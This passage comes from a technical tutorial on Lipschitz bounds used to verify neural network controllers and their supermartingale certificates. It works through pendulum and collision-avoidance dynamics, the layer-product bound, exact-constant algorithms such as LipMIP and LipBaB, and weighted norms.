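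$$v' = \text{clip}(0.9v + 0.75\sin\theta + 8u + 0.02\omega_2), \qquad \theta' = \theta + 0.05v' + 0.01\omega_1.$$

The clip function cuts off velocities outside $[-5, 5]$. Where it has no effect, the partial derivatives are:

| Input | Effect on next angle | Effect on next velocity | Column sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angle | $1 + 0.0375\cos\theta$ | $0.75\cos\theta$ | $1 + 0.7875\cos\theta$ |
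| Velocity | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.945 |
| Action | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 |

Where the velocity is clipped, it no longer depends on the inputs, so the column sums only get smaller. The angle column has its largest sum in the upright position, where $\cos\theta = 1$, so $L_{f,x} = 1.7875$ and $L_{f,u} = 8.4$.

In the collision avoidance task, an agent in the plane moves by 0.2 times its action, except near the two points $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Within 0.3 of $(0,1)$ the action gradually loses its effect and the agent drifts towards the point:

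$$f(x,u,\omega) = x + 0.2\left(d_1u + (1-d_1)\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\right) + 0.05\omega,$$

where $d_1$ grows from 0 at the point to 1 at distance 0.3. Moving by a small distance along one axis changes $d_1$ by at most $10/3$ times that distance. This shifts the next state by $0.2 \cdot \frac{10}{3}$ times the vector $u - (0,1)$. Both entries of $u$ lie in $[-1,1]$, so this vector has 1-norm at most $1 + 2 = 3$. Together with the direct effect of $x$, the column sum is at most $1 + 0.2\cdot\frac{10}{3}\cdot 3 = 3$. The same calculation applies near $(0,-1)$, so $L_{f,x} = 3$. The action is never multiplied by more than 0.2, so $L_{f,u} = 0.2$.

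The next table combines these constants with the average policy bounds that Badings and colleagues report for policies trained at $p = 0.8$. The last two columns are calculated from these values and omit the factor $L_V$.

| System | $L_{f,x}$ | $L_{f,u}$ | $L_\pi$ | $L_f(L_\pi+1)$ | $L_{f,x}+L_{f,u}L_\pi$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1 | 0.95 | 2.56 | 3.56 | 3.43 |
| Pendulum | 1.7875 | 8.4 | 0.70 | 14.28 | 7.67 |
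| Collision avoidance | 3 | 0.2 | 6.06 | 21.18 | 4.21 |

Splitting makes $K$ five times smaller for collision avoidance, so a uniform two-dimensional grid needs about 25 times fewer cells. It hardly matters for the linear system.

For the pendulum, the policy term $8.4L_\pi$ exceeds the state term when $L_\pi$ is above 0.21. At $L_\pi = 0.70$ it makes up 77% of the total. The initial training penalises policies only if their Lipschitz bound is above 10, and at 10 the share would be 98%. Halving $L_\pi$ from the values in the table lowers $K$ by 38% for the pendulum but by only 14% for collision avoidance. A tighter bound on the policy therefore helps much more on the pendulum, even though its policies already have the smallest constants.

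The split formula can still be far from exact, because the triangle inequality ignores the direction in which the policy acts and adds its corrections to the movement they counteract. For example, the policy $u = -0.1\theta - 0.1v$ pushes the pendulum back towards the upright position. Its constant is 0.1, so the formula gives $1.7875 + 0.84 = 2.63$. But near the upright position, each unit of tilt changes the next velocity by $0.75$ through gravity and by $-0.8$ through the policy, and the two nearly cancel. The exact constant of the closed loop over the whole state space is about 1.22.

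Constants worked out by hand can also be wrong. Badings and colleagues list $L_{f,x} = 1.4$ for a planar robot, a harmless overestimate, since the column sums of the printed dynamics reach only about 1.28. For their four-dimensional drone they list $L_{f,u} = 0.5$, but in the printed dynamics a unit change in one action changes a position by 0.125 and a velocity by 0.5, a total of 0.625. The formula or the constant could be a misprint, and the software may use other values. If a verifier did use 0.5 with these dynamics, its proof could be invalid.

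### Dynamics without a formula

If the model of the system is itself a neural network trained to predict the next state, the methods that bound $L_\pi$ and $L_V$ apply to it too. The layer-product bound can also give the split constants. Some columns of the first weight matrix multiply the state, and the others multiply the action. Keeping only the state columns gives a bound on $L_{f,x}$, and keeping only the action columns gives one on $L_{f,u}$. If the network predicts the change in the state instead, as many do, the bound on $L_{f,x}$ increases by 1.

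Sometimes the dynamics are unknown and only recorded transitions are available. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers certificates for deterministic systems with unknown dynamics. It groups the methods into those with statistical guarantees from sampled scenarios, those based on Lipschitz conditions, and those that exploit a known structure of the system. A Lipschitz condition makes it possible to bound the dynamics at unvisited states from the recorded transitions, but the transitions alone can't prove that the condition holds.

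The pendulum shows that an estimate from data can be far too low. Suppose that every recorded action was full torque in one direction or the other, $u = 1$ or $u = -1$. Both actions push the velocity past its clipping limit, so from the same state the next velocities are always 5 and $-5$. Ignoring noise, the next states are $10 + 0.5 = 10.5$ apart and the actions are 2 apart, which gives a ratio of 5.25. The true constant is 8.4, and more data of the same type would not correct the estimate.

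With noise, the largest observed ratio can also be too high. Noise alone can make the pendulum's next velocities from two states differ by 0.04. If those states are 0.001 apart, this can add 40 to the ratio. So the largest ratio in noisy data is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the constant.

A valid constant needs an assumption from outside the data. One option is a limit $M$ on how fast the slope can change. If every point lies within distance $r$ of a point where the slope is known, the true constant is at most the largest known slope plus $Mr$. Another option is a formula with uncertain parameters. For example, the pendulum's action constant is $1.26/m$ for a mass $m$, so if the mass is between 0.12 and 0.18, the lightest pendulum gives a valid constant of 10.5.

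Dynamics with contact may have no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a ball falls at 2 metres per second and bounces back at 80% of its speed. Ignoring gravity within a time step, its next velocity is about $1.6$ if it hits the floor during the step and $-2$ if it doesn't. Arbitrarily close starting heights can therefore lead to velocities about 3.6 apart, so no finite constant exists. Modelling the floor as a stiff spring makes the constant finite but large. If each metre of compression causes an acceleration of 10,000 metres per second squared, a time step of 0.01 seconds gives a slope of velocity against height with a magnitude of about 100, and a stiffer floor gives a larger one.

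Randomness that depends on the state can cause the same problem. Suppose a robot slips at state $x$ when a uniform random number $\omega$ is below $q(x)$, so that it slips with probability $q(x)$. For some $\omega$, the robot slips at $x$ but not at a state right next to it. The constant for fixed noise is then infinite, even if $q$ is smooth and the expected value of $V$ hardly changes between the two states. A verifier would have to treat the slip and the normal step as separate outcomes and bound how much their probabilities change between states.

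Interval bounds can avoid the need for $L_f$. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) use interval bound propagation to check the decrease condition of a continuous-time system on whole cells, and they split the cells that fail. Their theory still assumes Lipschitz continuous dynamics, so it doesn't cover jumps. In discrete time, however, a verifier could enclose the outcomes on both sides of a jump and use the larger value of $V$. The check would then fail in any cell where the worse outcome raises $V$ too much, and splitting the cell wouldn't remove the jump.

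### What a wrong model costs

Everything so far proves a claim about the model $f$. Suppose that for every state, action and noise value, the real next state is within $\delta$ of the model's prediction in the 1-norm. By the definition of $L_V$, the certificate's value at the real next state is then at most $L_V\delta$ higher than at the predicted one. The same holds for the expected value, so the decrease margin shrinks by at most $L_V\delta$. The check on the grid becomes

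$$\mathbb{E}_\omega[V(f(\tilde{x},\pi(\tilde{x}),\omega))] < V_{\text{LB}}(\tilde{x}) - \tau K - L_V\delta.$$

The initial and safety conditions stay the same because they don't involve the dynamics. The error only needs to be at most $\delta$ on average over the noise. Since $K$ depends only on the model's constants, the real system doesn't need a finite Lipschitz constant. A smooth model can be used for a system with small jumps, as long as $\delta$ bounds the difference between them.

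With $L_V = 40$, a model error of $\delta = 0.001$ makes the term $L_V\delta$ equal to 0.04. A finer grid reduces $\tau K$ but not this term. $L_V\delta$ has to be below 1 for the same reason $\tau K$ does. The pendulum's minimum $L_V$ is 30 at $p = 0.9$ and 330 at $p = 0.99$, so the sum of the errors in angle and velocity has to be below 0.033 and 0.003, respectively. Proving a higher probability with such a certificate therefore requires a more accurate model.

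Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, build this kind of robustness into the certificate for systems without random noise. Their certificate has to fall by at least $\epsilon$ at every state within $\delta$ of the predicted next state. They prove that the system then reaches the goal in finite time and never enters the unsafe set, despite any errors of size up to $\delta$ along the way. By the argument above, it suffices that $V$ falls by $\epsilon + L_V\delta$ at the predicted next state.

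They compare several ways to train for this. One uses an adversarial attack to search for the worst state in the neighbourhood, but may miss it. Others use a Lipschitz bound on the certificate, either to bound its values near the next state or as a penalty on the whole network. On a pendulum and a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, the perturbation they could certify grew by up to 4.6 times over the baseline. Under strong perturbations, the success rate in simulation rose by up to 2.4 times. These are the best cases, but they suggest that a small $L_V$ helps with robustness to perturbations as well as allowing a coarse grid.

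Their general formula for converting a 2-norm constant to other norms shouldn't be used for the 1-norm. For a certificate with $n$ inputs, it divides the 2-norm constant by $\sqrt{n}$, which can make the result too small. For example, the function $V(x) = x_1$ with two inputs has constant 1 in both norms, but the formula gives 0.71. For a scalar certificate, the formula is valid from the 2-norm up to the infinity-norm. In the 1-norm, the 2-norm constant has to be used unchanged.

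The error can vary with the state. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) allows disturbances whose limit depends on the state, and verifies the Lyapunov conditions with bounds on higher derivatives of the networks. On a grid, one can similarly use the largest $\delta$ within each cell, so that a poor model in one region doesn't reduce the margin elsewhere.

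Someone still has to supply a value for $\delta$. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size. One easily forgotten source of error is the time step. Neustroev and colleagues compare a discrete system whose state halves on average at each step with the continuous system it is meant to represent. Starting from 1, the discrete state has mean 0.5 after one unit of time and the continuous one about 0.61, an error of about 0.11. A discrete-time proof also does not rule out unsafe states between steps.

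The same approach works for sensor errors. If the policy sees $x + e$ instead of $x$, the action changes by at most $L_\pi\|e\|_1$ and the next state by at most $L_{f,u}L_\pi\|e\|_1$. For the linear system in the table, a sensor offset of 0.3 gives $\delta = 0.73$. At $p = 0.9$ the certificate needs $L_V \ge 7.8$, so $L_V\delta$ would be at least 5.7, far above the limit of 1.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses errors of this type to test certificates while the system is running. It keeps 16 pairs of policies and certificates fixed and disturbs the systems, with sensor offsets of 0.30 to 0.40 for the linear systems, slips for collision avoidance, and random torques that push the pendulum away from upright. It also slows the dynamics and weakens some of the controllers, so the figure 5.7 doesn't apply to its experiments.

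### The 1-norm on a grid of cubes

The 1-norm suits the derivation of $K$ because the length of a combined change in state and action is the sum of the two lengths. Its operator norm is also quick to compute. According to Kuang and Lin (2026) in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, a $d \times d$ matrix takes about $d^2$ operations, the same order as evaluating the layer. The layer-product bound in the 2-norm takes about $d^3$. But the infinity-norm is as quick to compute as the 1-norm, since it only replaces column sums with row sums.

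The drawback of the 1-norm and the infinity-norm is that they depend on the choice of axes. A 45-degree rotation of the plane has Lipschitz constant 1 in the 2-norm but $\sqrt{2}$ in the other two. Kuang and Lin note that the laws of mechanics are symmetric under rotation, so many stable mechanical systems don't contract in the 1-norm or the infinity-norm.

The 1-norm fits a grid of cubes poorly. A cube of half-width $h$ in $d$ dimensions has radius $h$ in the infinity-norm, but its corners are $dh$ from the centre in the 1-norm. The proof with mesh size $\tau = dh$ covers all states within that 1-norm distance of the centre, and the cube fills only half of this region in two dimensions, 22% in three and 9% in four.

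The following comparison is worked out here from the definitions and doesn't come from the cited papers. Let $g(x) = V(f(x,\pi(x),\omega))$ be the closed-loop map for a fixed $\omega$, with exact constants $K_1$ and $K_\infty$ in the two norms. $K_1$ is the largest absolute entry that the gradient of $g$ reaches anywhere, and $K_\infty$ is the largest sum of its absolute entries. A sum of $d$ entries is at most $d$ times the largest one, so

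$$h\,K_\infty \le h\,d\,K_1.$$

The left side is the cube's margin in the infinity-norm, and the right side is its margin in the 1-norm. With exact constants of the whole map, the infinity-norm is therefore never worse and can be up to $d$ times better if $g$ is steep along only one axis.

A verifier doesn't have these exact constants. It multiplies bounds for the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, and the inequality can fail for the products. In the infinity-norm, the linear system has $L_{f,x} = 1.045$ and $L_{f,u} = 0.5$, from the row sums of $A$ and $B$. Suppose that the largest slope of the policy along any axis is exactly 2.56, and that of the certificate is $v$. Their infinity-norm constants depend on how the slopes are spread over the two state variables. The table gives the margins in multiples of $hv$:

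| Slopes of certificate and policy | 1-norm margin | Infinity-norm margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Along one axis only | $2(1 + 0.95\cdot 2.56) = 6.86$ | $1.045 + 0.5\cdot 2.56 = 2.33$ |
| Equal along both axes | $2(1 + 0.95\cdot 2.56) = 6.86$ | $2(1.045 + 0.5\cdot 5.12) = 7.21$ |

The infinity-norm is almost three times better in the first case and 5% worse in the second, so even for this system, the better norm depends on the networks.

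Loose bounds on the networks can shift the result further. Suppose a certificate has $d$ inputs, hidden layers of $N$ neurons and one output, and all weights have the same absolute value. In the layer-product bound for the 1-norm, each matrix contributes a factor proportional to its number of rows, which is $N$ for every matrix except the last, where it is 1. For the infinity-norm, the factor is proportional to the number of columns, which is $d$ for the first matrix and $N$ for all others. The infinity-norm bound is therefore $d$ times larger, which exactly cancels the advantage of the smaller radius.

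With real weights, either norm can give the smaller margin. Each margin is valid on its own, so a verifier could compute both and use the smaller one, which adds little computation.

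## Why not multiply the layer norms, or compute the exact constant?

A verifier needs Lipschitz bounds for two neural networks, the policy and the certificate. The quickest way to get a bound is to multiply the operator norms of the network's weight matrices. This takes a fraction of a second, but the bound can be far too large. Computing the exact constant can take hours, even for networks smaller than the ones in the verification experiments.

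### The layer-product bound

If a network's activations never have a slope above 1, the composition rule turns the operator norms of its weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_n$ into a Lipschitz bound for the whole network, the layer-product bound:

$$L = \|A_1\|_1 \cdot \|A_2\|_1 \cdots \|A_n\|_1.$$

Each factor is a layer's largest absolute column sum, so the computation uses every weight once. A policy with two inputs, three hidden layers of 128 neurons and one output has 33,152 weights.

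*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) credits the first bound of this kind to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which multiplied the layers' operator norms in the 2-norm. Scaman and Virmaux extended the idea to any function that a program computes in a sequence of simple steps, including networks whose layers branch and rejoin.

The product of the layer norms is exact for some networks, such as those where all weights are non-negative and all columns within each matrix have the same sum. If all neurons are on, each layer multiplies the 1-norm of a small increase in one input by that layer's column sum. However, there is no reason to expect training to produce such weights.

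### Where the bound loses accuracy

The small network of Badings and colleagues from the first section has the matrices

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their largest column sums are 5 and 2, so the layer product is 10, which is 2.5 times the exact constant of 4.

Increasing $x_1$ by one unit changes the inputs to the two hidden neurons by $4$ and $-1$, a total of 5 in absolute value. Four of these units reach the first neuron, which has output weight 1, and one reaches the second, which has output weight 2. The layer product multiplies all five by the larger weight, which gives 10. Counting each path separately gives at most $4\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2 = 6$.

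The signs reduce this further. The path through the first neuron contributes $+4$ to the slope and the path through the second contributes $-2$, so the slope is only 2 when both neurons are on. The steepest slope is 4, where only the first neuron is on.

Even when all contributions have the same sign, they may never occur together. A controller with a dead zone, which ignores small deviations, could compute

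$$g(x) = \max(0, x - 1) - \max(0, -x - 1).$$

The product of the layer norms is 2. Each neuron contributes a slope of $+1$ when it is on, but the first is on only for $x > 1$ and the second only for $x < -1$, so the exact constant is 1.

Such losses can multiply from layer to layer. Scaman and Virmaux analyse this in the 2-norm, where the product is exact only if each activation layer maps the direction that one matrix stretches most to the direction that the next matrix stretches most. If these directions are random and each matrix has one dominant direction, every activation layer makes the product about $\pi$ times too large. With five weight matrices, the four activation layers between them make it about $\pi^4 \approx 97$ times too large. They present this as the largest improvement one can hope for, since real matrices have several important directions. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds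 for Deep Neural Networks* calls the product meaningless once the number of layers grows.

The gap is smaller on small trained networks. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, compared the layer product with the exact constant in the 2-norm. For 20 ReLU networks trained to compute the absolute value of a number, the product averaged 3.12 and the exact constant averaged 1.15. A network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on abalone measurements, had a product of 14.27 and an exact constant of 11.21. For a network with three hidden layers, trained on bike rentals, the values were 30,848 and 10,802. In these cases, the product was 1.3 to 2.9 times the exact constant.

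Jordan and Dimakis found larger gaps, a factor of about 3 for networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens and about 11 for networks trained on synthetic data. Their product includes an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ to convert between norms, so part of the gap comes from that conversion. The largest gradient they found at randomly chosen inputs was 42% below the exact constant for the digits and 33% below it for the synthetic data.

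### How many activation patterns are there?

Listing the activation patterns gave the exact constant of the small network, but a network with $h$ ReLU neurons has $2^h$ conceivable patterns. The policies of Badings and colleagues have 384 hidden neurons, so each has about $4 \times 10^{115}$ such patterns.

Most of these patterns never occur when the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. If there are 128 such lines, they cut the plane into at most

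$$1 + 128 + \frac{128 \cdot 127}{2} = 8257$$

regions. Within each region, the inputs to the second layer are linear in $x$, so its 128 neurons can cut the region into up to 8,257 pieces, and the third layer can do the same to each piece. The limit for the whole network is therefore $8257^3$, about 560 billion. With four inputs, one layer can create 11 million regions and three layers about $10^{21}$. A trained network may have far fewer regions than this, but an exact method still has to rule out a larger gradient in every region it doesn't visit.

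### No fast method works for every network

Scaman and Virmaux proved that the exact constant is hard to compute even with a single hidden layer. They showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer ReLU network has a 2-norm constant of at most a given number. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. They proved this by encoding one of those problems, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, in the weights of the network. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extended the result to other norms, including the 1-norm, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

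Jordan and Dimakis proved that approximating the constant is also hard, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Let $N$ be the size of a description of a scalar ReLU network. For any constant $c > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the network's 1-norm or infinity-norm constant within a factor on the order of $N^{1-c}$. The problem is therefore hard even when the permitted error factor grows almost in proportion to $N$.

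Froese and colleagues show that this result holds for networks with three layers, and that approximating the constant within any fixed factor is also NP-hard there. They convert a graph into a three-layer network that outputs zero everywhere unless the graph contains a certain clique, a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. The exact constant is 0 without such a clique and positive with one. Even an approximation within a factor of a million would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the NP-hard problem of detecting these cliques.

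The layer product is consistent with these theorems because it is fast but isn't guaranteed to be close to the exact constant. The theorems imply that every fast upper bound is very loose for some networks, though these may not be networks that a verifier encounters.

The running time also depends on the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues show that listing all regions takes about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps for $\ell$ weight matrices, width $n$ and $d$ inputs, up to a polynomial factor. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this is polynomial in the width. They also prove, again under the exponential time hypothesis, that the exponent has to grow in proportion to $d$. A pendulum with two state variables is therefore much easier than an image classifier with 784 pixels. But even with two inputs, three hidden layers of 128 neurons give $128^6$, or about 4 trillion, steps.

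### An exception for convex networks

If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, a ReLU network computes a convex function of its input. Froese and colleagues prove that solving $2d$ linear programs gives the 1-norm constant of such a network in polynomial time.

Along any straight line, the slope of a convex function never decreases. The slope in a given direction is therefore largest far out in that direction, where the biases no longer affect it. This largest slope equals the output of the network without its biases at the point one unit from the origin in that direction. The 1-norm constant is the largest such output over the $2d$ directions along the axes.

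The small network is an example because it has $A_2 = (1\;\;2)$ and no biases. Its outputs are 4 at $(1,0)$, 2 at $(-1,0)$, 2 at $(0,1)$ and 1 at $(0,-1)$. The largest output, 4, is the exact constant, and we can find it without listing any patterns.

The difficulty of computing the exact constant depends on the norm. For the infinity-norm, Froese and colleagues need $2^d$ linear programs. For every fixed rational $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is hard when parameterized by the number of inputs, even for two-layer convex networks. Only the 1-norm is known to be easy in this sense.

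A certificate usually can't be convex, though. A convex function that is at most 1 at two initial states is also at most 1 everywhere between them, so it can't be large at an obstacle in the middle.

### Writing the gradient as an optimisation problem

The 1-norm has a similar advantage for general networks. A scalar network's constant in the 1-norm is its largest absolute partial derivative, which takes $2d$ maximisations to find, one of $\partial g/\partial x_j$ and one of $-\partial g/\partial x_j$ for each input $j$. In the infinity-norm, the constant is the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives, which takes $2^d$ maximisations, one for each choice of signs. With four state variables, the 1-norm therefore takes 8 maximisations instead of 16. For a policy with $m$ actions, it takes $d \cdot 2^m$, because each of the Jacobian's $d$ columns has $m$ entries, whose signs can be chosen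 in $2^m$ ways. The number of maximisations is small when there are few inputs and actions, but each one still ranges over all activation patterns.

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, gives this search to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises a linear objective under linear constraints while some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU neuron gets a variable $a$ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input $z$ always lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the constraint

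$$l(1-a) \le z \le ua$$

connects the two. For $a = 1$ it requires $0 \le z \le u$, and for $a = 0$ it requires $l \le z \le 0$.

The solver also needs the gradient. Backpropagation computes it from the last layer to the first, and at each neuron it multiplies an entry $y$ by $a$. A product of two variables isn't linear, but if $y$ always lies between $q$ and $r$, four linear inequalities force $v = ay$:

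$$qa \le v \le ra, \qquad y - r(1-a) \le v \le y - q(1-a).$$

For $a = 1$ the second pair becomes $v = y$, and for $a = 0$ the first pair becomes $v = 0$. The same kind of constraint can express absolute values and maxima, so a single program can encode the whole norm. LipMIP only works on a bounded set of inputs, because every neuron needs finite limits $l$ and $u$. A verifier meets this requirement because its state space is bounded.

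Jordan and Dimakis found that LipMIP took an average of 69 seconds on digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. On synthetic-data networks with hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, it took an average of 39 seconds, with a standard deviation of 35. The time therefore varied greatly between networks of the same size. If time runs out, the solver can stop and return a valid upper bound.

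### Splitting the input space

LipBaB, by Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, divides the inputs into smaller and smaller regions. At a point where no neuron's input is exactly zero, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is

$$J = A_n \Lambda_{n-1} A_{n-1} \cdots \Lambda_1 A_1,$$

where $\Lambda_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. If a neuron can be either on or off within a region, LipBaB replaces its entry by the interval $[0,1]$. Multiplying out the matrices with interval arithmetic gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. The largest absolute values in these ranges form a matrix whose norm is a Lipschitz bound for the region.

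The small network shows how the search continues. At the start both neurons are undecided:

1. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ lies in $4\cdot[0,1] - 2\cdot[0,1] = [-2, 4]$, and the one with respect to $x_2$ lies in $[-1, 2]$. The bound is 4, but LipBaB doesn't yet know whether any input reaches it.
2. It splits the plane along the line where the first neuron switches. If this neuron is off, the bound falls to 2. If it is on, the bound is still 4.
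3. It splits the region with the larger bound along the line where the second neuron switches. With both neurons on, the constant is 2. With only the first on, it is 4.

The last region has no undecided neurons, so its value of 4 is exact. No other region has a larger bound, so 4 is the constant of the whole network, and LipBaB can stop without splitting the half where the first neuron is off. It has processed five regions, including the whole plane. Bhowmick and colleagues prove that LipBaB never processes more than $2R - 1$ regions for a network with $R$ linear regions, which is seven here.

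Before splitting a region, LipBaB uses a linear program to check that both parts contain inputs. Afterwards, it checks whether the state of any other neuron has become fixed. Because of its rounding tolerance, the solver can occasionally accept an activation pattern that no input produces. The reported constant may then be too large, but a proof that uses it is still valid.

Bhowmick and colleagues tested LipBaB on four small classifiers with three outputs each. The first has four inputs between 0 and 1, and the others have ten inputs between 0 and 0.1. The table gives their results for the 1-norm:

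| Hidden layers | First interval bound | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5 | 8.78 | 5.96 | 0.11 s |
| 15, 10 | 15.11 | 10.41 | 0.25 s |
| 20, 15, 10 | 101.71 | 48.05 | 3.1 s |
| 30, 30, 30 | 131.73 | 19.37 | 56 s |

The first interval bound took at most 0.2 seconds, but for the largest network it was almost seven times too large. LipBaB can also stop early with a valid bound. On that network, its bound was 33.9 after 9 seconds and 25.9 after 22 seconds.

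Splittgerber extended LipBaB to all networks built from continuous piecewise linear functions, including ones that sort their neurons instead of applying ReLU. On the four networks in the table, the new version reproduced the published constants to more than ten decimal places. Computing the constant in the 2-norm over all possible inputs took 37 seconds for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons, trained on wine quality data. With 24 neurons per layer, the computation hadn't finished after 12 hours. It took almost 11 hours for the bike rental network, which has only 44 hidden neurons, and didn't finish within 24 hours for a sorting network of the same shape.

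Restricting the inputs makes the computation faster. For a sorting network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, it took 377 seconds over all inputs, but 5 seconds when each of the 11 inputs was between $-0.1$ and $0.1$.

These times are a poor guide to how long a control network would take. The networks that Žikelić and colleagues verified have 256 hidden neurons, several times more than any network timed here. But they have only two inputs, so they may have fewer regions than their size suggests. Even at half an hour per network, three rounds of their learner-verifier loop would use up its three-hour limit.

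### Exact constants of random networks

For networks with random weights, theory can estimate the exact constant without computing it. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with $d$ inputs, one output and $L$ hidden layers of width $N$. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$, except in the last layer, where it is 1. This is a variant of a common way to initialise networks.

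If the biases are zero and the network is wide enough, then with high probability the exact constant has the following size, up to a fixed factor:

| Norm on the input | Size of the exact constant |
| --- | --- |
| 1-norm | $\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ |
| 2-norm | $\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ |
| infinity-norm | $d\,\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ |

"Wide enough" means that $N$ is at least on the order of $dL^6\ln(eL)$. Depth has little effect, since going from 3 to 30 hidden layers raises $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ only from 1.4 to 2.1. The lower bounds still hold with non-zero biases. For common bias distributions, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound of order $\sqrt{d}\,(\sqrt{L} + \sqrt{\ln N})$ in the 1-norm.

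Surprisingly, the exact Lipschitz constants in the 1-norm and the 2-norm are of the same order. At any one input, the gradient resembles a vector of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. For $d = 100$, its length is about 10, but its largest entry is typically below 3. For the 1-norm constant to be of the same order as the length, a single partial derivative must be far larger than is typical somewhere in the input space. Sampling gradients at random inputs is therefore especially misleading in the 1-norm when the input has many dimensions. With two or four dimensions, the effect is small.

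In the 1-norm, the layer product grows by a factor of at least about $1.13\sqrt{N}$ with every hidden layer, because this is the typical absolute sum of a column of $N$ weights with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$. The exact constant doesn't grow this way because the weights have random signs and most of their contributions cancel. For two inputs and three hidden layers of 128 neurons, the product is roughly 8,000. This network is too narrow for the theorem to apply, but for wide networks with the same depth and number of inputs, the formula in the table gives about 2, up to the unspecified factor.

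For the same random weights, the layer product in the 2-norm is only about 140. Because the network has a single output, this is also a valid bound in the 1-norm. Training changes the weights, so the difference may shrink or reverse for a trained policy or certificate. A verifier can compute both products and keep the smaller one.

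## How do weighted norms and averaged activations tighten the bound?

The layer-product bound treats a change in any hidden neuron the same, although some neurons affect the output far more than others. Badings and colleagues correct this by giving each neuron its own weight in the norm. They combine these weighted norms with averaged activations, an older technique that accounts for some of the cancellation between positive and negative contributions. Both techniques only require multiplying matrices and adding up their entries, so a verifier can repeat them whenever the learner changes the networks.

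### A norm for each layer

A weighted 1-norm multiplies each coordinate by its own positive weight before adding:

$$\|x\|_w = \sum_i w_i |x_i|.$$

These norm weights are separate from the entries of the network's weight matrices. The composition rule only requires that we use the same norm for one layer's output and the next layer's input, so we can choose any norm weights for each hidden layer. An activation function with slope at most 1 still can't increase distances, because each coordinate has the same norm weight before and after the activation.

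Let $w^k$ be the norm weights of layer $k$, with $w^0$ for the inputs and $w^n$ for the outputs. The operator norm of the matrix $A_k$, which leads from layer $k-1$ to layer $k$, is then

$$\|A_k\|_w = \max_j \frac{1}{w^{k-1}_j}\sum_i w^k_i\,|(A_k)_{ij}|.$$

This is the largest column sum again, but each row counts according to the norm weight of the neuron it leads to, and we divide each column by the norm weight of the neuron it comes from. The proof is almost the same as without weights. The triangle inequality gives

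$$\|A_k x\|_w \le \sum_j \Big(\frac{1}{w^{k-1}_j}\sum_i w^k_i\,|(A_k)_{ij}|\Big)\, w^{k-1}_j |x_j|.$$

Replacing every bracket by the largest one proves the bound, and a vector with a single non-zero entry again reaches it.

The product of these operator norms is a Lipschitz bound from the weighted input norm to the weighted output norm, but verification needs a bound in the ordinary 1-norm. To get one, Badings and colleagues set all output norm weights to 1 and scale the input norm weights so that the largest is 1. The weighted norm of an input change is then never more than its ordinary 1-norm, so the product is also a valid bound in the ordinary 1-norm. They also scale the norm weights of each hidden layer so that the largest is 1. This doesn't change the product, because doubling all norm weights of a hidden layer doubles one operator norm and halves the next.

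### Working backwards from the output

Some norm weights give a better product than others. Algorithm 1 of Badings and colleagues finds the best ones in a single pass from the last matrix to the first. For each matrix $A_k$, it does the following:

1. Compute the sum $\sum_i w^k_i |(A_k)_{ij}|$ for every column $j$.
2. Call the largest of these sums $K_k$.
3. Set the norm weight $w^{k-1}_j$ of each neuron in the layer before to its column's sum divided by $K_k$.

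The bound for the network is the product $K_1 K_2 \cdots K_n$.

The small network from the first section has $A_2 = (1\;\;2)$ and the columns $(4, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ in $A_1$. Its output has norm weight 1, so the column sums of $A_2$ are 1 and 2. The larger sum is $K_2 = 2$, and dividing both sums by it gives the two hidden neurons norm weights of $\tfrac12$ and 1. With these weights, the first column of $A_1$ has a weighted sum of $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$ and the second has $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1.5$. So $K_1 = 3$, and dividing by it gives the inputs norm weights of 1 and $\tfrac12$. The bound is $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, compared with a layer product of 10.

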